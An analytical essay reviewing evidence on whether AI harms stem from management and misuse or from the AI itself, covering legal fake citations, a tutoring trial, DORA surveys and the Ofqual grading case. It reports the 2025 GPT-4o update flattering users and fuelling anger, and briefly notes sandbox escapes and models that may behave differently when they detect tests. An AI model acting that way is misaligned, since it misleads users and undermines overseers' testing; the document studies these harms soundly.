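*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a short workshop for middle-school pupils, who then used a language model to solve science problems. Pupils who had taken the workshop were less likely to accept a prompt that left out important information, were better at judging when a vague prompt would lead to a poor answer, and asked more follow-up questions. A good course should achieve this, and these results are more convincing than a survey in which people say they have become more critical. But the workshop improved the pupils' final work only modestly, and scores remained limited whether or not pupils had taken it. The researchers caution against treating the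 results as evidence of lasting learning.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a course could help people resist persuasion. Participants played a language model going through the stages of its training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers, and chose between responses to earn a reward, and they saw how a model can learn to appeal to people's emotions. Other participants watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then dealt with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or steered them towards a certain hotel.

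Among the 274 people in the analysis, those who had played the game had 42% lower odds of doing what the AI wanted than those who had watched the video. The drop in the share of people who gave in would be smaller than 42%. If half of the video group gave in, about 37% of the players did. The game would then have protected roughly a quarter of those who would otherwise have given in, and the rest would still have done so.

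The confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller than the estimate. The p-value was 0.045, just below the usual threshold. Participants also encountered the persuasive AI in the same session as the course, so the result doesn't show whether staff would still be careful months after training, when they are busy and the AI has been right all that time.

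Fan and colleagues did find a hint that the course had taught people more than suspicion. Among those who paid, people who had played the game gave more to the charity on average than people who had watched the video ($71.81 versus $62.54), but less to the AI that had no good cause ($43.18 versus $60.82). However, the course also affected who paid at all, so the two groups of payers may not have been alike.

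## Do well-run organisations escape the harm?

Besides training its staff, an organisation can decide who may use an AI system and for which jobs, limit what the system can access, and pay for enough reviewers to check its work. If AI harm is mainly a management problem, organisations that do these things well should suffer little of it. There is good evidence that well-run organisations get more out of new technology, but much less that they avoid the harm, partly because most researchers have measured only the benefits.

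### Who gets the most out of new technology

Some of the best evidence for the management explanation is older than today's AI. After 1995, American productivity growth sped up, especially in industries that used computers heavily. Europe's did not, although European firms could buy the same machines. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared workplaces in Europe by ownership. American multinationals got more output from their computers than other multinationals did. Workplaces taken over by American multinationals also got more from their computers afterwards than workplaces taken over by other multinationals.

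A takeover changes who runs a workplace without moving it to another country, so national laws can't easily explain the American advantage. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen traced most of it to stricter management of people, such as rewarding and promoting good performers and dealing with bad ones. Two firms can buy the same technology and get very different results because of how they are run. But the economists measured output, not harm, and a firm could earn more from its computers while also losing more data.

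Gene Kim, a software researcher, reports a similar pattern with AI in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA is a Google Cloud research group that grew out of earlier work by Kim and others. When Adidas tried generative AI, teams that could change their own software independently and got quick feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central business system gained little or nothing. These figures also measure returns, and they come from the company itself.

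In interviews, people who build AI have also blamed management for failed projects. For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry of the research organisation RAND spoke to 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. Many blamed leaders who misunderstood the problem they wanted AI to solve, or who cared more about using the latest technology than about solving the problem. They also mentioned poor data, weak infrastructure and problems that were too hard for AI. That last cause is partly specific to AI, though choosing too hard a problem is also a management mistake.

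Engineers may be quick to blame their bosses, and RAND did not observe the projects itself. It also studied project failure rather than harm. A medical AI that a hospital abandons before using it is a failed project that harms no patients, while a popular one that misleads doctors may look like a success.

The RAND researchers cite an estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other information technology projects. They did not measure this themselves. If it is right, bad leadership alone is unlikely to explain the higher rate, unless firms give their AI projects to worse leaders.

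### DORA's survey of software teams

DORA came closer to measuring harm. Between 13 June and 21 July 2025, 4,867 people who work in software answered its survey, and over the preceding year its researchers had interviewed 78 people at length. They studied several outcomes, including instability, which they measured by asking how often a release of new code needs an immediate fix and how often a team has to make an unplanned release because of an incident.

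DORA compared people who were alike in the respects it had measured but had adopted AI to different degrees. Those who had adopted it more reported being more effective, with better code, faster delivery and better results for their organisations, but they also reported more instability. The year before, DORA had estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput (the speed and volume of delivery). The software analyst firm RedMonk (2025) pointed out that the link with throughput has since turned positive, but the link with instability remains. According to TechTarget, DORA measured outcomes differently in the two years, so we can't tell whether the link with instability has weakened.

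DORA's main conclusion is that AI is an "amplifier". *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) says, "AI doesn't fix a team; it amplifies what's already there." To support this, DORA tested 15 features of organisations that might change what AI does for them, and found that seven did.

| Feature of the organisation | What went better with AI when the feature was strong |
|---|---|
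| Clear AI policy that staff know about | Individual effectiveness, organisational performance, friction at work and, less certainly, throughput |
| Good internal data | Organisational performance |
| AI tools connected to internal data | Individual effectiveness and code quality |
| Frequent saving and easy undoing of changes | Individual effectiveness and team performance |
| Work in small batches | Product performance and friction, but with a smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
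| Focus on the needs of users | Team performance, which got worse with AI when this focus was missing |
| Good internal platform (shared tools for building and releasing software) | Organisational performance, but with more friction |

This supports the management explanation. For example, AI adoption greatly benefited organisational performance when the internal platform was good, but made a negligible difference when it was poor.

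The table leaves out instability because DORA did not report that any of the seven features weakened the link between AI and instability. In the invented example of the four software firms, AI did far more harm at the badly run firm than at the well-run one. DORA found that kind of interaction for AI's benefits, but not for instability, the harm that DORA's slogan is often used to explain.

The interaction may still exist. Researchers generally need many more people to detect an interaction than an average effect, and DORA randomly gave each respondent one of four survey versions, so not everybody answered the questions about these features. Still, a manager who adopts all seven has no evidence from DORA that instability will fall.

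Organisations with good internal platforms had slightly more instability, whether or not people used AI. DORA's researchers think this may be because teams take more risks when they can easily undo a failed release. They consider the extra instability acceptable as long as the product doesn't suffer. But among people who used AI heavily, instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA's test therefore found no support for the argument, which some people make, that teams using AI can repair faults so quickly that instability hardly matters.

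DORA attributes the instability largely to organisations that haven't adapted to the speed of AI. This is plausible, but DORA admits that its survey can't explain why throughput improved and instability did not. The survey can at least compare heavier and lighter AI use in similar surroundings, unlike RAND's interviews or the study of takeovers.

The difference may not be an effect of AI itself. Teams with unstable software may turn to AI for help, and the data come from a single survey in which people described their own work. DORA's measure of AI adoption also combines how often people turn to AI with how much they rely on it and trust its output. People who trust AI more may check its output less, so part of the link with instability could come from trust rather than the amount of AI use. For reasons like these, DORA describes its results as comparisons rather than effects. Google also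 sells AI tools, which gives it a reason to prefer a management explanation, but it still published the awkward result about instability.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to calculating the return on AI, describes the rise in instability as temporary, an early cost of learning to use AI. It relies on the 2025 survey for this, but a single survey can't show that a problem will pass. The guide's hypothetical example assumes that a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56 when it adopts AI, and that the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. The company would then have 3.36 failures a year on average instead of 2.5. At four hours of downtime per failure and $100,000 an hour, the extra failures would cost about $344,000 a year. About a third of the extra failures come from making more releases, and the rest from each release being riskier. Managers can usually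 control the number of releases more easily than the risk of each one.

Newer evidence suggests that some of the problems do pass. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from a newsletter of the software-testing company CircleCI, covers more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. The share of runs that succeeded on the main version of a program had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing failures sooner. CircleCI did not separate teams with AI from teams without it, so better management, better models or both could be responsible.

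### Accidents in whole systems

Kroll and colleagues make a more general argument for looking at organisations, drawing on systems safety, a field that studies how accidents arise from the way people, machines, rules and incentives interact. An accident can happen even when every part works as intended. In one of their examples, American health providers used an AI model to decide which patients should get extra care. The model used each patient's past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. But less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. The developers had worried about bias but overlooked this. The harm would have been the same even if doctors and nurses had followed every instruction.

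Their argument gives the management explanation some of its best support. Some organisations operate safely with unreliable equipment by investigating small irregularities before they become serious, valuing maintenance, and having people check one another's work. A language model is also an unreliable component, so these methods may well help with AI. Other organisations ignore warning signs. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned that launching in the cold was dangerous, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor.

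Kroll and colleagues object to designers who leave the hard decisions to users and then blame bad results on misuse. They do not conclude that users should simply take more care. For example, if a hospital makes a nurse responsible for checking a chatbot's advice about medicines, people will blame the nurse for missing a dangerous recommendation, even if the chatbot gave the nurse little information to judge it by. Factory owners and machine makers once blamed workers for injuries in much the same way. In 1915, a safety writer proposed the better solution of building machines that wouldn't continue until the worker had taken the safe step.

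Managers can't simply order a safer culture either. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warns against treating culture like an operating system that someone can install. An official critic of a firm's AI projects will achieve little without access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over decisions. In experiments on teams, appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when the others knew the disagreement wasn't genuine.

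This argument has two weaknesses as evidence about the reply. First, Kroll and colleagues mostly discuss organisations that had disasters. Plenty of other organisations also rush their work and ignore bad news without having a disaster, so we can't tell from these cases how much a better culture reduces the risk. Second, they define an "AI system" to include the people, incentives and procedures around the model, which makes every AI accident a failure of the whole system, however badly the model behaved. This definition is useful for finding remedies, but we can't use it to work out how much harm the model adds.

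### Law firms with rules

Courts are a more direct test, because lawyers had to check their citations long before AI. A language model asked for a supporting case can invent one, with a convincing name, court and date, whereas an ordinary legal database only finds documents that somebody has put into it. Looking up each case takes little time, so "check that every case exists" is a fair definition of proper use.

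Butler Snow, an American firm with hundreds of lawyers, had rules about using AI for legal research and had warned its staff about invented cases. In 2025 one of its partners used ChatGPT to add citations to two court documents in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, and did not check them. The partner admitted knowing the firm's policy. Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers and removed them from the case, but did not punish the firm because she found it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct.

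In this case, the partner's conduct explains much of the harm and poor management at the firm explains little, because the partner broke a clear rule that would have prevented the harm if followed. But the tool still invented the cases, and the firm's good policy did not stop them from reaching the court.

Invented citations can also get past several people in turn. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, a large international firm also working on the case. They used it in a brief without knowing that AI had produced the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute was at first persuaded by some of the citations and discovered the problem only on looking them up. Review by colleagues failed because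 each person assumed somebody else had checked the citations.

At Morgan & Morgan, one of the largest injury firms in the United States, a lawyer used the firm's own AI platform to find cases for a lawsuit against Walmart. Eight of the nine cases cited in the court filing did not exist. Telling staff to use only approved tools would not have prevented this, because the lawyer was already using the firm's own.

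Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about invented citations and similar AI errors. It contained more than 500 cases in November 2025 and had passed 1,000 by the spring of 2026. People representing themselves accounted for somewhat more than half of the cases, and lawyers for most of the rest. We can't use the database to work out how often AI leads to a false citation, because it includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about, and its growth partly reflects wider use of AI and more suspicious judges.

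The management explanation is hard to apply to people who represent themselves in court, because they have no managers. Nobody gave them a policy or a training course, and many can't afford a legal database. A court can warn them, but better management at law firms won't help them.

Among the lawyers, however, the pattern supports the case for good management. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, studied 114 American cases in which lawyers had filed such errors, and found that about 90% of the firms were small or had only one lawyer. Large firms can pay people to check citations, which probably prevents many mistakes. But small firms are far more common, so we can't say how much safer large firms are without knowing how many documents each kind files with the help of AI.

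Even very good rules can leave some failures at a large firm. Imagine a firm that files 10,000 documents a year with the help of AI, of which 100 contain an invented case before anyone checks them. If its checks catch 95% of those, the firm will still file five documents with invented cases each year. A newspaper could fairly report that the firm's rules had failed, even though they had prevented 95 failures out of 100. Software might do better if, much like the machine guards of 1915, it blocked the final document until it had found every cited case in a legal database.

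### More work than reviewers can check

Most of these rules depend on people having the time and ability to check the AI's work. AI can reduce both, so using it may weaken the culture that managers rely on to control it.

The harm affects time first, because AI speeds up producing work far more than checking it. At Spotify, AI helped more than double the number of code changes developers added each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). As a result, Spotify reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo faulty releases. We would expect a well-run company to do this, and it suggests that controls that were good enough before AI no longer were.

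Companies that sell tools to software teams report similar pressure elsewhere. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes developers who completed 21% more tasks with AI and added 98% more changes, while their organisations delivered no faster. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports an Atlassian survey which found that engineering leaders spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week also fell from 68% to 26% in a year. These companies could profit from worries about unchecked code, so their figures are less convincing than a trial's would be.

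Extra volume can cause harm even if the AI's work is as good as a person's. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 80% of the faults. Ten faulty changes get through. AI then doubles the team's output, and 5% of the changes are still faulty. If the same reviewers have to rush and catch only half of the faults, 50 get through. If the firm pays for enough extra reviewers to keep catching 80%, 20 get through. The managers could have prevented 30 of the 40 extra faults by paying for more review. The other ten come from making twice as many changes.

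This explanation is mostly about management, because any tool that doubled a team's output would cause the same problem. But part of the problem is specific to AI. People who write code themselves have to think about it as they go, so they review it first. When an AI writes the code, the person who submits it may understand it hardly any better than the colleague who has to approve it. DORA also warns that faulty AI code can look remarkably similar to correct code, so each change may need more attention when reviewers have less to give.

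### Doctors who stopped using AI

Managers can pay for more review time, but a skill that staff have lost is harder to replace. The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports results from four centres in Poland that began using AI to mark possible growths on the screen but continued to do some examinations without it.

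Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop was real and AI caused it, doctors working without AI found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

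The study did not randomly assign doctors to get used to AI, so something else may have contributed to the drop in detection. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it, and the doctors may have been busier or more tired. If so, part of the drop has a management explanation. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, which was below the earlier rate, although randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able.

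The study therefore gives some reason to suspect that AI weakens doctors' unaided work, but doesn't settle the matter. If AI does have this effect, telling the doctors to use it properly won't help, because they were already using it as intended. The hospital would need to schedule regular work without AI and measure how well its doctors perform without it. That is a management decision, but it would only be needed because of the AI's effect on the doctors. Managers may also meet resistance, as METR did from developers who no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

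### Targets for using AI

Managers are entirely responsible for some of the pressure. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that he now expected everyone to use AI well and that it would count in their performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. Amazon's target of 80% weekly use for its coding agent was similar.

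Such a target can make sense at first, since people may need a push to try a tool that would help them. But a manager can measure how often somebody uses AI much more easily than how carefully they check it. An employee who rejects bad output and does the job by hand may look worse than one who accepts it, so employees can be penalised for the care that managers are relying on.

DORA's interviews suggest that AI also changes what managers ask for. One developer said that stakeholders now expected more work in less time, and described a hard deadline set by the company's leaders. The researchers heard this from enough people to suspect that some organisations were demanding more work because AI saves time. AI makes these demands seem reasonable, but managers decide whether to make them. They could instead let staff spend some of the saved time on checking.

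Even DORA's definition of good management includes some of this pressure to use AI. DORA uses four questions to measure whether an organisation has a clear AI policy, and one asks how far people feel their employer expects them to use AI. A firm with a strict target for AI use could therefore score well on that question. DORA found that clear policies went with greater benefits from AI, but its questions did not cover whether the policy was wise. More AI use also went with more instability, so a firm could follow DORA's advice, get more done and still have more failures to repair.

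## Does the harm change when the AI changes and the users do not?

The most direct way to test whether the AI itself contributes to the harm is to change the AI, as Chapanis did with the levers, without retraining the users or changing how they are managed. If the harm then rises or falls, use alone can't explain it, because the users were equally skilled and careful with both versions. If they behave differently with the new version, the new version caused that change.

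This test also rules out one excuse. When trained users still come to harm, someone can always blame the training, but no one in this test was trained.

Researchers rarely test two versions of an AI on the same people. Instead, they can randomly assign people to one version or the other, or send the same messages to both and compare the answers.

### Two tutors built on one model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The trial ran in about fifty classes in autumn 2023, according to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, the teacher explained a topic, then the pupils practised on problems and sat an exam on very similar ones without laptops, books or notes. Practice and exam both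 counted towards their grades.

One group practised with only their textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed only to act as a maths tutor. The third group had GPT Tutor, which looked the same and ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had different hidden instructions. These instructions, which teachers had helped write, were to give hints one step at a time instead of answers, and they included the correct solution to each problem.

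| Compared with pupils who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with AI | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam score, without AI | 17% lower | About the same |
| How much pupils thought they had learned | About as much | More |

The percentages are relative to the scores of pupils without AI. If those pupils had averaged 60 marks out of 100 on the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50.

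The chat logs suggest why. Most pupils with GPT Base just asked for the answer and copied it down. Pupils with GPT Tutor asked for help and tried to work out the answers themselves.

The researchers assigned the programs at random, so the pupils with GPT Tutor were presumably just as lazy, on average, as the first group. Laziness alone therefore probably doesn't explain the first group's loss on the exam, though Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people could be in trouble if they use AI "sort of lazily". The loss required both pupils who wanted the answers and a program that gave them, and changing the program was enough to remove most of the harm.

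Both programs used GPT-4, so the result concerns the product's design rather than the model's abilities, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 is bad for learning in every product built with it. Even if only the instructions were at fault, the harm still came from the AI product, because the way it responds when pupils ask for an answer is part of the product, whether that comes from training or from hidden instructions. Developers use both to fix problems. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with some safety problems in a new model by changing the hidden instructions on its chat website, and that it was working on the training for later models.

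### Hints or correct solutions?

The two programs differed in accuracy as well as hints. The Hechinger Report notes that GPT Base got about half of the problems right. Its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time, and its method was wrong 42% of the time. GPT Tutor made far fewer mistakes because it had the solutions. So pupils with GPT Base may have done badly because they skipped the practice, because they learned wrong methods, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need two more groups, one with a program that gives hints but has no solutions, and one with a program that has the solutions and shows them to pupils.

 

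Wrong answers from the AI are unlikely to fully explain why people can learn less when they use it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned less even with an assistant that could solve their tasks, and a pupil who copies a correct answer still misses the practice. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools many earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer models, though that doesn't prove there is none.

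The trial took place in one school and one subject, when chatbots were still a novelty, and it measured only short-term learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and links generative AI to less study time and less learning on a commercial maths platform. That study was not an experiment, and it doesn't show what a better-designed chatbot would have done.

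GPT Tutor also did not raise pupils' exam scores above those of pupils who had no AI. Alp Sungu, another of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". More specialised systems may do better. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. The model, which its makers had adapted for teaching, did at least as well as human tutors. But a human tutor reviewed every message it drafted, so good supervision may explain part of the result.

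An ordinary chatbot does not harm everyone's learning, either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), students learned more with ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special instructions to give hints. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of those who used it as working with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% as having it do the work for them. These students were undergraduates writing an essay, and they had a newer model than the Turkish pupils. They also had little reason to rush, because they could not leave the session early. Any of these differences might explain why they learned more with AI while the Turkish pupils learned less. The same design can evidently harm learning in one setting and help it in another, so users and rules matter as well.

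### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

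OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Worse prompting by all those users does not explain a problem that began on a Friday and ended by the following Tuesday. A change that a company makes and reverses within days is better evidence that the AI is responsible than a permanent change, because users' habits and experience change too slowly to account for the effects.

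But OpenAI published no figures on how much more often the updated model flattered people or how many people were harmed, so it is hard to judge from this episode how much harm such a change does. The episode is still good evidence that an update can change how an AI treats its users.

Users did contribute in one way. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the problem, along with other changes that had individually looked beneficial. But no single user could have prevented the problem by rating answers more wisely. A user could have told ChatGPT to be more critical, but people who enjoy hearing that they are right have little reason to do so.

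Poor management also explains this well, but the management was OpenAI's rather than its customers'. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later described this as "the wrong call". As with Anthropic's decision to leave out some of Mythos 5's training exercises, the managers' mistake affected users through the AI's behaviour.

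### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives figures on how its models respond to people who may be in a mental health crisis. It estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

To compare a new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether each of more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations was desirable. In separate automated tests, it used other AI models to grade the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5.

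| Type of conversation | Drop in undesired responses from GPT-4o to new GPT-5, according to clinicians | August GPT-5: responses that passed the automated test | October GPT-5: responses that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated tests used the same difficult conversations for both versions, so users' prompting skill can't explain the change. Somebody in distress would have gotten the better response without learning anything new.

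The size of the improvement is less certain. The clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had set up, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the automated tests were built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, which can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each respond badly to a different 10% of messages. If a company tests both only on the messages that the first model got wrong, the first will score 0% and the second 100%, even though they are equally good. OpenAI's selection was surely less extreme, but it probably exaggerated the gap. The clinicians' more modest figures may be a better guide, although they come from a comparison with a different old model.

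Both sets of figures also describe what the models wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. Better responses should help, but OpenAI did not measure how many users recovered or came to harm. Averages like these cannot establish what caused the harm in a particular case, such as the death of the teenager Adam Raine, which is the subject of a lawsuit.

### When a new version is a poor test

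Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes with Claude Mythos 5.2 in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). That may mean the model is safer, but a newer model may also be better at recognising tests, and may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

OpenAI estimates that in real conversations about mental health, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% less common after the update to GPT-5. Around the same time, it expanded access to crisis hotlines, began sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks, which makes it harder to say how much the new model itself achieved. But these are all changes to the product, so they still count against the view that the harm comes only from how people use it.

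The users may change as well. Suppose 1,000 people use an old model, and 100 of them are in distress. It responds badly to 10% of the distressed users and 2% of the others, or 28 people in all. A new model halves both rates, but because it is known to be kinder, 600 of its 1,000 users are in distress. It responds badly to 30 of them and 4 of the others, or 34 people in all. A company that only counted bad responses would think the new model was worse, although it is better for both groups.

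A new version can also reduce one harm while slightly increasing another. On a test of short factual questions, the October version of GPT-5 gave false answers 52% of the time, up from 49% for the August version. Anyone who says the new version is safer needs to say which harm they mean.

### Does better design just enforce proper use?

A defender of the reply could say that GPT Tutor made pupils practise properly, so the Turkish trial confirms that proper use prevents the harm. This fairly describes how the hints worked. Pupils with GPT Base could also have asked for hints, and those who did would probably have learned more.

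But this defence supports only the prevention claim, not the causal claim. If a different set of hidden instructions leads the same kind of pupils to practise properly, the original product was part of the reason the others didn't. The remedy claim is also weaker, because the pupils improved without any training in how to use AI.

Anyone who makes this defence also accepts that design can prevent harm that ordinary teaching did not. The pupils had a teacher in the room and an exam that counted towards their grades, which are the usual ways to get pupils to practise. Most of those with GPT Base still asked it for the answers. They also thought they had learned as much as everyone else, so they had no obvious reason to change their habits.

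A lesson on using AI might still have worked. The researchers did not try one, and testing it would require another group with GPT Base and a good lesson. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that a lesson would help some pupils but not all. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot, for example, ignored explicit warnings not to use AI.

Changing the program's design has drawbacks that teaching pupils how to use it doesn't. A program that only gives hints will frustrate a pupil who has already solved the problem and wants to check the answer. Contractor and Reyes's students did well with a chatbot that let them choose, and some of them might have learned less from a more restrictive one.

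A head teacher who chooses GPT Tutor over GPT Base is making a good management decision because the two programs affect the same pupils differently. But the school also has to get pupils to use the better product. Pupils who can open ordinary ChatGPT at home can still get the answers there, so the school may need to have them do some of the practice in class.

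## When has AI been blamed for what people decided?

People also make the opposite mistake, blaming software for what people decided. The substitution test can expose this too, because in these cases much the same harm would have occurred without the AI.

### The "mutant algorithm"

In 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic, so pupils needed grades for exams they had not taken. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Exam boards then calculated A-level grades, on which many university places depend, using a method that the regulator, Ofqual, had chosen. About 39% of the results were lower than the teachers' grades. After the results came out that August, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

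The method was simple enough to do by hand. The boards started from the spread of grades that a school's pupils had got in the subject from 2017 to 2019, as the diagram in Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020) shows. They adjusted this spread if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the grades in the order that teachers had ranked the pupils. They used the grades that teachers had suggested only for small classes.

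Suppose 10% of a school's history pupils got an A in those three years, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D. Suppose also that this year's 20 pupils did about as well in their earlier exams as those pupils had in theirs. A clerk with the teachers' ranking would give the top two pupils an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. The pupil in third place would get a B, even if the teacher expected an A and the pupil would have earned one.

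A clerk following the same rule would therefore have produced the same grades, but more slowly. A sensible clerk might have questioned some of them, such as a fail for a capable pupil at a school where somebody had failed the year before. But a clerk who could change those grades would be following a different rule, and Ofqual could also have had people check the computer's results.

People also chose the rule's aim. In March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) told schools that the model would maintain standards "both between centres and over time". This was a reasonable aim, since teachers' grades were more generous on average than past results. But anyone who ties a school's grades to its past results has to accept that some strong pupils at weak schools will lose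 out.

Ofqual also decided to ignore whether a school had been improving, arguing that schools' results rose and fell so inconsistently that any prediction of a trend would probably be "unacceptably unreliable" (Ofqual, 2020). Emails in Schools Week (Dickens, 2021) show that someone warned before the results came out that inequality would be "baked into the system" and that improving schools would suffer.

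On 17 August, four days after the A-level results came out, the government decided to give pupils the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This reversed the downgrades without anyone having to fix the algorithm, although results were then much more generous than in earlier years.

### What makes a management explanation good

The management explanation of the 2020 grades is good because it attributes the harm to a specific decision to tie each school's grades to its past results. It also predicts that this decision would have done the same harm without a computer, and identifies a change that would have prevented it. Ministers made that change, and the downgrades went away. Someone who says only that Ofqual was badly run could say the same after any failure, and hasn't told us what anyone should have done differently.

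People who blame management often leave out the prediction that the harm would have happened without the AI. For example, the Reddit users who blamed the developer for the deleted files named a decision and a change that would have saved the work, but gave no reason to think the files would have disappeared without the agent.

The prediction must also cover how often the harm occurs and how bad it is, and the change must be one people could reasonably have made at the time. The early warning about the grades shows that nobody needed hindsight to see the problem.

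### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* (2024) reports that Moffatt claimed the $880 fare difference, and the airline answered that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure. Air Canada therefore blamed the customer as well as the chatbot.

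Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". This was the tribunal's reading of an argument that the airline had not explained, though people often repeat it as if the airline had used those words. The tribunal's paragraph appears in an email exchange among lawyers including Daly (2024).

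The tribunal rejected the argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It ordered Air Canada to pay about $812, including interest and fees.

Under the substitution test, it is fairly clear that the airline should pay. Holding it responsible would have been just as reasonable if the same wrong sentence had been on an ordinary web page, or if an employee had said it over the phone.

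It is harder to say why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because nobody seems to have given the tribunal evidence about how it worked. If it picked its replies from a prepared list, somebody had written or approved the mistake, and we can explain it without reference to AI. If it composed its own replies, it may have invented the policy, which an ordinary web page can't do. ChatGPT was not released until the end of that month, so a prepared list seems more likely, but this is a guess.

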